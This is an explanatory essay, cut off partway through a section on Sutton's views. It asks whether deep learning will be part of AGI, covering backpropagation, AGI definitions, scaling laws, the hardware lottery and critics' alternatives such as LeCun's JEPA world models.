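# Will deep learning be part of AGI, and can a technique's role in a breakthrough be known in advance?

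## What does it mean for deep learning to be part of AGI?

Deep learning is a method for training neural networks, which are programs made of many simple connected units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections step by step to reduce a measured error. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Today's strongest AI systems are built with deep learning, including large language models (LLMs), which developers train first to predict text and then train further. Researchers still disagree about whether AGI will be built with it too. Some expect deep learning to be a core ingredient, while others think it will be one component among several or that another method will replace it.

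People disagree about this partly because nobody has all the facts yet and partly because the terms are unclear. People say "deep learning" when they mean LLMs, they use "AGI" for quite different levels of ability, and "part of" is vaguer than it looks.

### How deep learning works

A neural network turns numbers into other numbers. The input might be the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and the output a score for each possible label. The network computes the output through layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights (the strengths of its connections), adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. Without that function, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer. The weights hold what the network has learned. GPT-3, an early LLM, had 175 billion of them.

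A network's weights start out more or less random, and training automatically adjusts each one in whichever direction lowers the error. For example, a network with a single weight of 0.5 turns an input of 2 into an output of 0.5 × 2 = 1. If the right answer is 3 and the error is the square of the gap, the error is (1 − 3)² = 4. Calculus gives the slope of the error with respect to the weight as 2 × (1 − 3) × 2 = −8. The slope is negative, so a larger weight would give a smaller error. With a step size of 0.05, which the engineer chooses, the new weight is 0.5 − 0.05 × (−8) = 0.9. The output is now 1.8, and the error has fallen from 4 to 1.44. More steps of the same kind bring the weight closer to 1.5, where the error is zero.

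This procedure is called gradient descent, and the gradient is the list of slopes, one for each weight. The slopes are harder to compute in a deep network, because a weight in an early layer affects the error only through all the layers after it. Backpropagation solves this by working backwards. Suppose the 2 in the example was the output of an earlier layer. The slope of the error with respect to that 2 is 2 × (1 − 3) × 0.5 = −2, so a slightly larger number there would have reduced the error. The algorithm uses this −2 to compute the slopes for the earlier layer's weights, then moves back another layer. One backward pass computes the slope for every weight in the network.

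In *Deep Learning for AI*, their 2018 Turing Award lecture, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton describe deep learning as using many layers of representations and learning connection strengths by following a gradient. They argue that depth matters because each layer can combine the previous layer's features into more abstract ones, and deep networks often generalise better than shallow ones with the same number of weights.

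Their description doesn't specify what the error measures. In an LLM's first phase of training, the error is large when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next. In reinforcement learning, a reward for good results replaces the known right answer. An LLM that learns from rewards is still a layered network, and training still adjusts its weights using a gradient.

### Four nested levels

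Arguments about the future of deep learning often slide between four categories, each of which sits inside the one before.

| Level | What defines it | Examples that fall outside the next level |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | Connected units with adjustable weights | Networks whose weights come from simulated evolution |
| Deep learning | Many layers, with weights learned by gradient descent | Convolutional networks for images; Mamba and S4 for long sequences |
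| Transformers | Layers built around self-attention | Transformers that detect objects in images |
| Current recipe | Transformer-based language models, scaled up, trained further by reinforcement learning and given tools | (narrowest level) |

The transformer is a neural network design from 2017. For each word in a text, a self-attention layer computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It scores the word's query against the keys of the other words, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to take a weighted average of the values. This lets the network process each word using relevant words from anywhere in the text.

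*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), describes how developers now use this design. They pretrain a large transformer on human-written text, then train it further in several stages, which have begun to use as much computation as pretraining or more. After that the weights stay frozen. In use, the system gains further ability from longer chains of reasoning, looking things up and tools such as code interpreters.

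Because the levels nest, a rejection travels only one way. Someone who thinks that the current recipe will fail can hold that another kind of transformer will succeed. Someone who gives up on transformers can keep deep learning. Giving up on neural networks, on the other hand, means giving up on everything narrower as well. The same holds for probabilities:

P(current recipe) ≤ P(transformers) ≤ P(deep learning) ≤ P(neural networks)

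where each term is the chance that AGI will contain something from that level. A person could put the first at 30 percent and the third at 90 without contradiction. "LLMs are a dead end" is therefore not a verdict on deep learning, and many who say it want to replace one deep network with another. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, for example, recommend world models, learned internal models that predict how a situation will change, and researchers usually train those by gradient descent too.

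### Paradigm shifts and evolutions

A paradigm is a shared set of methods and assumptions within which a field works. The term can be used broadly or narrowly, and Bengio and colleagues apply it to two broad traditions in AI. Researchers in the logic-inspired tradition see step-by-step reasoning as the essence of intelligence, and they write symbols and rules of inference by hand. Those in the brain-inspired tradition start from learning and design rules for changing the connections in a network. Leaving the brain-inspired paradigm, in this broad sense, would mean abandoning neural networks.

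Genewein and colleagues use "the current AI paradigm" much more narrowly, to mean roughly the current recipe. They distinguish evolutions of this recipe from true paradigm shifts. Evolutions are topics that a large community is already working on with frontier-scale models. They list near-unlimited context, working memory, robust decisions in interactive environments, and continual learning (acquiring lasting knowledge and skills after the initial training). They report a fairly broad consensus that the recipe falls short of human-level AGI without such additions. Paradigm shifts are more drastic changes, such as a completely new architecture or optimisation procedure. Their examples include spiking neurons (units that communicate in pulses, as brain cells do), analog computing, explicit world models, and pretraining by reinforcement learning instead of text prediction. They think such shifts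 will probably come when the evolutions reach their limits, and that predicting them is nearly impossible.

This distinction between shifts and evolutions is useful for planning research, but it doesn't separate deep learning from other techniques. Pretraining by reinforcement learning is listed as a shift, yet it could still use a layered network trained with gradients. Mamba and S4, which do without the transformer's attention, appear in the discussion of evolutions. The size of the research community is also an odd criterion, since an idea could change from a shift to an evolution merely by becoming popular. So a forecast that AGI "needs a new paradigm" is incomplete until the forecaster says what has to change, which might be the training data and objective or the neural network itself.

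### What counts as AGI

Mark Gubrud was the first to use the term AGI, in 1997, for systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can work with general knowledge. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) recounts this history and proposes a test based on ten cognitive faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. The test compares a system's scores on a battery of tasks with those of a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. It measures only what a system accomplishes, regardless of how. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Morris and colleagues had settled on the same principle in 2023 after analysing nine earlier definitions and case studies.

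That neutrality leaves open whether deep learning will be part of AGI. A definition that specified a mechanism would partly answer the question. Joscha Bach, an AGI researcher interviewed by Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, holds that a truly intelligent system should not need to train on the entire internet. By that standard, a network could match people at every task and still fail because of how it learned.

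Even among definitions based only on performance, the question changes with the level of performance required. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that the LLMs of the day were already AGI, because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas treats generality and level of intelligence as separate dimensions. He considers a pocket calculator superhuman but narrow, and the first LLMs general but barely articulate. In September 2026, after the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. If they are right, the first AGI already exists and came out of deep learning, so there is little left to ask about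 it.

Stricter definitions reopen the question. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult across ten abilities, each worth 10 percent of a total score, and counts only 100 percent as AGI. GPT-5, a 2025 model, scored 57 percent overall and zero for storing new long-term memories. Newer models have improved since then, but a system that stores no lasting memories still can't score above 90 percent, however well it does elsewhere. The same system might meet the definition from Genewein and colleagues, which requires median human performance on *most* cognitive tasks. Continual learning is therefore a condition of AGI under the first definition but may not be under the second, which matters a good deal to anyone who doubts that frozen weights are enough.

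The Decoder reported that Legg also distinguishes "minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform, from "full AGI", which covers the whole range of human cognition, including developing new scientific theories. Deep learning could be enough for minimal AGI but not for full AGI.

The definition of AGI also affects how much time rival methods have. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Those forecasts are old and the survey's wording accounts for some of the gap, but 69 years would be ample time for another approach to overtake deep learning.

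Goldfeder and colleagues would drop the term "AGI". They argue that humans are not general, only well adapted to the tasks that evolution made important, so a definition of general intelligence that uses humans as its standard contradicts itself. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, replies that this confuses general with universal intelligence, and that a brain could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. The objection to the word "general" is fair, but it matters less for the question about deep learning, because we can ask instead whether deep learning will be part of a system with a stated list of abilities.

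### Four meanings of "part of"

Suppose an LLM spends months writing and testing programs, and one of them matches people on nearly all cognitive tasks. That program consists of explicit rules and a search procedure, with no layers or learned weights. It keeps working as before when the LLM is switched off. Was deep learning part of this AGI?

Smaller versions of this invented case have already happened. Genewein and colleagues list discoveries by AI systems, including faster algorithms for matrix multiplication and a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about quantum computers. The multiplication algorithms run without the neural network that helped find them.

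On the most demanding reading, deep learning is part of an AGI if it accounts for much of what the system can do. The imagined program doesn't meet this standard because it contains no network. Real systems will be harder to judge. Burnell and colleagues advise testing a system as a whole, with its built-in tools, because the parts may not be separable and developers often don't disclose how the system works internally. Removing the network wouldn't measure its share either, because a system can stop working when it loses a minor part, as a car does without its fuel pump.

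Deep learning might instead be a minor component. For example, a network could turn camera images into a list of objects for a symbolic planner that does the rest. The imagined program fails this test too, though adding a small speech recogniser for convenience would make it pass. In 2018 Hassabis called deep learning "one component" and thought that AI might need another half-dozen or dozen breakthroughs like it, as Mind Matters' *Deep Learning won’t solve AI* (2018) reported. That remark is about the number of components, not their importance, and one component of thirteen can still account for most of a system's abilities.

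Deep learning could also be part of AGI by descent. An AGI might contain no deep learning in today's sense but still owe its design to it, if its makers kept ideas such as learned representations or attention and changed the rest. If the LLM merely recombined old methods of search and logic, the imagined program descends from the logic-inspired tradition. But if the program's rules imitate something that researchers first saw inside trained networks, it descends partly from deep learning, and inspecting the finished code might not reveal this.

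Last, deep learning might have been only a tool for discovering the design. The imagined program clearly passes this test, but this is a very weak sense of "part of". Compilers and computer chips would also be part of AGI in this sense, and as more researchers use LLMs to write code and run experiments, it will be hard for any future design to fail the test.

So two people who had bet on opposite sides of whether deep learning would be part of AGI could agree on every fact about this machine and still both claim to have won. For most purposes, it's best to use the demanding reading, which requires deep learning to provide much of the machine's capability, because that bears on what researchers should build. The tool reading bears instead on how soon an alternative might appear.

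### The first AGI and any AGI

The claim that deep learning will be part of the first AGI is about one system. The claim that it will be part of any AGI is stronger, because it covers every AGI that anyone could build, and a single one without deep learning would disprove it.

Theory gives some reason to doubt the universal claim. AIXI is a mathematical agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its environment, gives more weight to simpler ones and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Genewein and colleagues treat it as the upper limit of machine intelligence, and its definition doesn't include a neural network. AIXI therefore shows that general intelligence does not inherently require deep learning. It doesn't show that a practical alternative could be built, because no computer can run AIXI exactly and practical approximations have not driven modern AI.

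Brain emulation is a more concrete route. Researchers would scan a human brain in enough detail to copy its cells and connections, then run the copy on a computer. If this worked, the result would be AGI by almost any definition based on performance. It would be a neural network in the broad sense, but not deep learning, because its connection strengths would come from the scanned brain rather than from gradient descent. Researchers could still use deep learning as a tool, for instance to trace nerve fibres through millions of images.

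Which system becomes the first AGI depends less on the considerations above than on which methods already work, how quickly they improve, and where the money and researchers go. Deep learning starts far ahead on all of these counts. Someone can therefore be confident that deep learning will provide much of the first AGI's capability and still reject the claim that every AGI must contain it. For example, a system built on an LLM might be the first to reach Legg's minimal AGI and then, within a few years, help design a full AGI that works without deep learning.

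## Why do many researchers expect deep learning to be a core ingredient?

Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop backpropagation, made the forecast that became the title of a 2020 interview, *Deep learning is going to be able to do everything*. He said this would require quite a few conceptual breakthroughs and a massive increase in scale. That is roughly what it means to expect deep learning to be a core ingredient of AGI. Deep learning would provide most of the system's capabilities, but the networks could look very different from today's.

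Five arguments support this expectation, and some of them support other methods just as well.

### The brain

The human brain is a network of fairly simple units that learn by changing the strengths of their connections, so at least some networks of this kind can be generally intelligent. Bengio and colleagues write that this observation motivated research on artificial neural networks. There is no comparable example in nature of general intelligence built from hand-written rules.

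A brain and an LLM may have little in common, though, beyond being networks. Deep learning is distinctive in how its weights change, so the argument supports deep learning in particular only if brains learn in a similar way. Neuroscientists have doubted this since the 1980s. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a survey of learning rules, lists several features of backpropagation that are hard to reconcile with living tissue. For example, the backward pass can't start until the forward pass has finished, and the network must store all its activity in the meantime. In the standard algorithm, errors also travel back through connections exactly as strong as the forward ones, but a nerve fibre carries signals in only one direction.

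Some of these objections have weakened. According to the 2018 essay *Brains and backprop*, Hinton gave up for a decade on the idea that the brain uses backpropagation, because of the problem with backward connections. In 2016, Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues at DeepMind found that, under certain conditions, a network could learn about as well when errors travelled back through fixed random connections. *Backpropagation and the brain*, a later paper by Lillicrap, Santoro, Hinton and colleagues, proposed that feedback connections slightly change the activity of neurons, and that the size of the change can stand in for the error. In *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026) simulated a circuit modelled on the visual cortex that approximates backpropagation without separate forward and backward phases. A simulation can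 show only that brains could learn this way.

The best direct evidence comes from mice. In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) linked eight to ten neurons in each mouse's cortex to a striped pattern on a screen. The pattern turned towards a rewarded angle when one group of these neurons was more active than the other, so the researchers knew which cells had to become more active and which less. They then recorded the dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives its input. When the error was falling, the dendritic signals grew in one group and shrank in the other, relative to the activity of the cell bodies. The reverse happened when the error was rising. A single signal broadcast to all cells, as happens with dopamine, should have affected both groups in the same way. All six mice showed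 the difference, and learning broke down when the researchers suppressed the dendritic signals. MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, the team's department, reported the study's publication in *Nature* in February 2026.

This is good evidence that individual neurons receive their own teaching signals, which backpropagation requires, but it isn't evidence of backpropagation itself. The signals tracked how the error was changing, whereas classical backpropagation uses the error itself, and the researchers don't yet know where the signals come from. A task with ten neurons also can't show whether errors pass down through many layers, which is the problem backpropagation solves.

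*Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (Song, Millidge and colleagues, 2024) argues that the brain learns by a method other than backpropagation, called prospective configuration. In its example, a bear sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day its ear is injured, so it smells the salmon but hears nothing. Backpropagation would weaken the connections that led the bear to expect the sound. Some of these also support its expectation of the smell, so it would expect that less too. In prospective configuration, the neurons first settle into the activity that would have predicted the actual outcome, and the weights change only afterward, to preserve that activity. The bear still largely expects to smell salmon. In simulations, prospective configuration beat backpropagation when a network had to update after every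 experience, learn from few examples or learn several tasks in turn.

Even if Song and colleagues are right, their model is still a layered network whose weights change step by step to reduce a measured quantity, so it arguably counts as deep learning without backpropagation. A commenter on *Brains and backprop* similarly argued that backpropagation is just an efficient way to compute gradients, and that the important question is whether the brain learns by gradient descent.

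Hinton also answers that backpropagation may be better than whatever brains do. Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, observes that thousands of identical digital copies can study different data and share what they learn by averaging their weight changes. At a panel held that year by CBMM, a research centre at MIT, he called such systems "probably just a better form of intelligence that couldn't evolve" because they use so much energy. If so, a difference between brains and backpropagation is no obstacle to AGI. But supporters who argue this way can't also cite similarities to the brain as evidence for backpropagation, because they would then be counting both a match and a mismatch in its favour.

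On performance, the evidence so far supports Hinton's view. The review *Local processors* reports that several of the more brain-like learning rules have not yet matched backpropagation at image classification or large-scale language modelling.

The brain is strong evidence that neural networks, broadly defined, can be generally intelligent. It is weaker evidence for deep learning, and almost no evidence for transformers or learning from text. Evolution also gave brains built-in structure. Another commenter on *Brains and backprop* thought this structure might matter more than the learning rule, since children seem to hear too few sentences to work out grammar from scratch.

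### The Bitter Lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the reinforcement-learning researcher Rich Sutton (2019) argues that AI researchers have repeatedly built their own knowledge of a problem into their programs. This helped at first, but progress then levelled off, and a more general method that used far more computation eventually overtook them. Sutton attributes this pattern to computation getting steadily cheaper. Over the few years of a typical project, the computation available looks fixed, so adding human knowledge seems the only way to improve, but over a slightly longer period the cheaper computation matters more.

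| Field | What researchers built in | What won | Was it deep learning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Human understanding of the game | Massive search on special hardware (1997) | No |
| Go | Human knowledge and features of the game | Search, combined with learning from self-play | Partly |
| Speech recognition | Knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract | Hidden Markov models, later deep networks | At first no, later yes |
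| Computer vision | Edges, simple shapes, hand-designed features | Convolutional networks | Yes |

As the last column shows, the lesson is about scalable methods, of which deep learning is one. Sutton, who has since criticised LLMs, names search and learning as the two kinds of technique that seem to scale without limit. The program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess relied on search and hardly learned at all. Speech recognition is even stronger evidence against reading the essay as a prediction about deep learning. Hidden Markov models, which represent speech as a chain of statistical transitions between sounds, beat the hand-built systems because they used more computation and less human knowledge. Deep networks later beat them for the same reason. Deep learning could likewise be the most scalable method only until somebody finds a better one.

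Deep learning currently makes better use of large amounts of computation than any other learning method. Search complements it more than it competes with it. Go programs, for example, use neural networks to decide which moves are worth exploring. A forecaster who accepts Sutton's argument therefore has some reason to bet on deep learning for the near future, and less reason to bet on it over fifty years.

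DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that scale has kept winning but asks how wide a range of problems Sutton's lesson covers. Sutton's cases were favourable. A computer can play millions of games of chess and see who won, and researchers could collect large sets of recorded speech and labelled pictures. Text was favourable too, because a prediction can always be checked against the actual next word. It is less clear what would provide the feedback for a job such as running a company for ten years.

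### Scaling laws

For language models, researchers can measure what additional computation buys. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 transformers with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted a formula to their results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, the error that pretraining reduces. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over a text. A token is a word or part of one. N is the number of parameters (in practice, the weights) and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because the next word can't always be known. A/N^a is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from its limited training. The values of E, A, B, a and b come from fitting the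 formula to the data.

The constants that the paper published were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, they give:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(10^9)^0.34 + 410.7/(10^11)^0.28 = 1.69 + 0.354 + 0.342 ≈ 2.39

With ten times as many parameters and the same data:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(10^10)^0.34 + 410.7/(10^11)^0.28 = 1.69 + 0.162 + 0.342 ≈ 2.19

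The tenfold increase divides the middle term by 10^0.34, or about 2.2, and leaves the other two unchanged. A loss of 2.39 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 11 equally likely tokens (e^2.39 ≈ 11), and a loss of 2.19 reduces that to about 9. The next tenfold increase, to 100 billion parameters, would lower the loss by only 0.09 more, and adding parameters without more data could never bring it below 2.03.

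Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that developers should increase parameters and data in equal proportion, and that the large models of the time were trained on far too little data. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took as much computation as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives a loss of 1.94 for Chinchilla and 1.99 for Gopher. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests, even though the experiments behind the prediction had used models less than a quarter of Chinchilla's size.

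The original constants have since been corrected. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published graph and found that the original fit was poor. The fitting program had stopped too early, and the original paper had rounded the exponents too much. The corrected constants give a much higher E, the estimated loss of a perfect predictor, of 1.82. In the example above, they give losses of 2.37 and 2.17, so the gain from ten times the parameters is almost the same. *Skaling* (2026) has since proposed a modified formula that was more accurate in most of its comparisons, though *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) still describes the 2022 approach as widely used. Researchers disagree much less about whether the curve exists than about its details. *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still described loss as falling smoothly and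 predictably with compute, data and parameters.

A company can estimate roughly what loss a training run will reach before paying for it, which is unusual in AI and makes very large investments easier to justify. But being able to estimate the loss doesn't mean the company can predict what the model will be able to do.

One reason is that the loss is an average over all tokens, most of which have little to do with any particular ability. A model can improve slightly on a million routine words and still miss the one step on which a proof depends. Another is that small improvements on the steps of a task can combine, so steady progress would look like a sudden new ability. If a task takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right 90 percent of the time, it completes the task 12 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it succeeds 82 percent of the time.

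Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them, or 39 percent. On the others, performance fell as models improved, went up and down, showed no clear trend, or jumped suddenly. Changing the text used to measure the loss could even reverse which training data appeared better. Lourie and colleagues think better techniques may remove some of this irregularity.

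*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) offers a good partial reply, reporting that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, even if their architectures differ. So a lower loss is a fairly reliable sign of a more capable model, although it is hard to predict which capabilities the model will gain. If this finding holds widely, it also suggests that the transformer isn't essential, because another network that reached the same loss would be just as capable.

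The loss doesn't capture abilities that don't help to predict text. A model could reach the floor E and still be unable to remember next month what it learned today. Bengio and colleagues argue that scaling alone will not fix some deficiencies of deep learning, such as its need for far more examples than people require and its fragility when conditions change. They want to fix these problems with better neural networks.

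### The record to December 2026

The difficulty of predicting abilities matters less once the models exist and people can test them. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its *Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026 reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, up from the previous high of 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In September, Epoch estimated that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a five-point increase would take about four months.

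AI systems have also started to settle famous open problems. A startup, Physical Superintelligence, proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture using a research system that ran an unreleased Anthropic model. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026), the system found the proof on the third day of a run. Scott Aaronson, one of the two people behind the conjecture, reported that human experts have worked through the proof and that Lean, a program that checks every logical step, has certified it. In an open letter to the psychologist Steven Pinker, the blogger Scott Alexander mentions that an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe moving fluids.

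Alexander's letter is mainly about people who expected progress to stop. Pinker had doubted since 2019, the time of GPT-2, that these systems would become more intelligent. In 2022, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published an essay titled *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. He also pointed out that year that GPT-2 and GPT-3 couldn't say how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and adds another. GPT-4 could answer that question. In 2023, Pinker noted that current AIs couldn't work out that a person who was alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that they would improve exponentially.

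Alexander concludes that there is no compelling argument for placing the limit of this progress at any particular point, including just below human level. That seems right, but there is also no compelling argument for placing it above human level. The critics' mistakes about where progress would stop don't show that it has no limit.

Some critics also made narrower claims than their headlines suggested. Marcus objected to relying on scale alone, and developers have changed much more than scale since 2022. Critics who said a bigger GPT-3 would not be enough may well have been right. But most of what developers added, including reinforcement learning, is still deep learning, so the record since then counts in its favour.

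A more serious objection is that today's systems are so uneven. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on the news site Transformer, compares a teenager who learns to drive in about 50 hours with Waymo's driving system, which has covered more than 200 million miles. Neither that system nor an LLM can both drive and write an article. Alexander expects continued improvement to bring even the weak areas past human level eventually. He cites a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explained about 80 percent of the variation in models' benchmark scores, much as general intelligence does in people. If abilities rise together, the weak ones should rise too. But the study is weaker evidence about the abilities that most worry critics, because the factor can reflect only abilities that have benchmarks, and a skill at which every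 model fails completely adds no variation to explain.

### The hardware lottery

Deep learning's success may also be partly due to luck. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that a research idea can win because it suits the hardware and software of its time, even if it isn't the best idea. Neural networks lost out to other approaches for decades, until researchers ran them on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips designed for video games. A GPU performs thousands of simple multiplications at once, and a layer of a neural network consists mostly of such multiplications.

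Software also helped. Bengio and colleagues credit free tools such as PyTorch, which automatically compute gradients by backpropagation. A student can now build and train a deep network without deriving the mathematics, but someone testing an unusual learning rule may have to write much of the code from scratch.

The chips also influence how networks learn. Fetching a weight from memory takes a lot of time and energy, so on current hardware it is more efficient to run many examples through the network for each fetch and then make one averaged update. Bengio and colleagues note that learning converges faster if the network updates after every example, and that future hardware might make this practical. Updating after every example is also one of the conditions under which Song and colleagues found their rule superior. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* concludes that no alternative matches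 backpropagation's combination of scalability, generality and "hardware alignment". The last of these depends partly on which chips companies chose to make.

A better method could lose to deep learning because it runs poorly on existing chips. A rival that needed a third of the arithmetic but ran at a tenth of the speed would take more than three times as long to train. Most laboratories would drop it, and they might not discover its advantages. As *Brains and backprop* points out, a learning algorithm with slightly too little computation may not work at all, so a small experiment can't always distinguish a bad idea from a good one that needed more computation.

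One commenter on that essay estimated that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given the computers, software and data of 2017 but none of its AI research, could plausibly get close to the state of the art in about three years. If that is even roughly right, deep learning needed better computers, software and data more than it needed new ideas, and some neglected method may be in the same position now.

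Companies have already bought chips and hired people for deep learning, so the next deep learning project is cheaper than a project of any other kind. Deep learning could therefore be part of the first AGI simply because a better method was ten years behind. The article in Transformer raises the possibility that LLMs may reach AGI before any alternative is ready.

If networks trained by gradient descent could never acquire some ability that AGI requires, investing in more chips would only bring them to that limit sooner. Existing hardware also suits some alternatives better than others. GPUs can multiply matrices for any purpose, so a world model or a successor to the transformer can run on them, while spiking neurons and analog computing need new machines. The hardware advantage therefore protects deep learning as a whole better than it protects its current form.

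The lottery also makes the rest of the evidence harder to interpret. No rival to deep learning has had comparable hardware, money or attention, so nobody knows how well one would do on equal terms. This matters for deciding which research to fund, but much less for predicting what the first AGI will contain, because the competition to build it won't be on equal terms.

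## What do critics think is missing, and how much of deep learning would they keep?

Most prominent critics of LLMs would keep deep learning in some form. Some want to replace the LLM with another kind of deep network. Others want to combine neural networks with explicit programs, and a few think nobody has yet found the main learning algorithm that AGI will need. Many critics have predicted that LLMs would be unable to do certain things, and results from 2025 and 2026 contradict some of these predictions.

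### World models learned from video

Yann LeCun developed the convolutional network in the late 1980s and later spent 12 years as Meta's chief AI scientist. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he left to found AMI, which builds world models, with about $1 billion from investors. LeCun thinks LLMs will become even more useful for writing code but will never lead to human-level intelligence, according to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. He objects that they learn from text, without contact with the physical world, and keep no lasting memory of new experiences.

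LeCun often supports this with a calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry two million bytes a second, the child has taken in 16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10^14 bytes, roughly as much as the training text of a large language model. But raw bytes exaggerate what the child learns, because each moment of vision is nearly the same as the one before. Children born blind also develop general intelligence, so sight can't be essential, although touch and action might be.

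His alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). If a video shows a car driving past a tree on a windy day, a model that has to predict every pixel must predict how each leaf will move, which is nearly impossible and doesn't matter. JEPA avoids this by predicting a summary of the scene. A network called an encoder turns the visible part of the video into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a second encoder does the same for a part hidden from the first. A third network, the predictor, uses the first embedding to guess the second. The training program then compares the guess with the actual embedding. If the guess is (0.8, 0.1) and the actual embedding is (1.0, 0.3), the squared error is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. Gradient descent reduces this error by adjusting the first encoder and the predictor.

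Because the error is not measured in pixels, the encoders can leave out the leaves and keep the car. They could also produce the same numbers for every video, in which case the error would be zero and the network would learn nothing. Meta's video version, V-JEPA, helps prevent this by making the second encoder a slowly updated copy of the first, with no gradient of its own.

Meta's researchers trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video, then used less than 62 hours of recordings from robot arms to train a predictor that also takes the robot's action as an input. To carry out a task, the system encodes the current camera image and a picture of the goal. It runs many possible sequences of actions through the predictor and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal. The robot performs the first action, and the system plans again from the new image. In 2025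 Meta reported success rates of 65 to 80 percent at picking up and placing unfamiliar objects in environments that were not in the training data. Transformer notes that this kind of planning still works only for fairly short, specific tasks.

This is all deep learning. The V-JEPA encoders are transformers, like LLMs, so LeCun's main disagreement with the LLM companies is about what a network should learn from and what it should predict. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *AMI Labs ou l'ambition d'une IA qui comprend le monde* describes the company's world models as a complement to LLMs, a milder position than calling LLMs a dead end.

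The evidence for JEPA is promising but limited. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that papers by LeCun's circle in May supported JEPA's training target but found that current models are still brittle. Cadot's *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve* (2026) reports that in October, LeCun and Randall Balestriero published a study in which a small model represented the world better than an LLM 660 times its size. If the result holds up, that is good reason to doubt that size matters most. But even with its better internal representation, the small model doesn't yet have the LLM's range of abilities.

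GPT-6 Astra can work out how a simple, unfamiliar environment behaves and then plan in it, which an LLM shouldn't be able to do if LeCun is right. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, in turn-based games that come without rules or stated goals, Astra wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules in its own shorthand and used them to plan. It needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of the levels. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, which sounds like the current approach, though the company has disclosed little about the design.

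So it is now hard to argue that LLMs can't build world models at all, but they may still be unable to build a good enough model of the physical world. The games follow fixed rules and contain no chance events, whereas a robot in a kitchen has to deal with wet plates and people walking past.

### Learning from experience

Rich Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, thinks LLMs learn the wrong thing. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that an LLM learns to predict what a person would say, while an intelligent agent needs to predict what will happen. In his view, an LLM that imitates text can't check its predictions against results, as an agent acting in the world can, and it has no goal that would make one outcome better than another. Sutton thinks animals and infants learn mainly by trying things, and that an AI system should do the same for as long as it runs.

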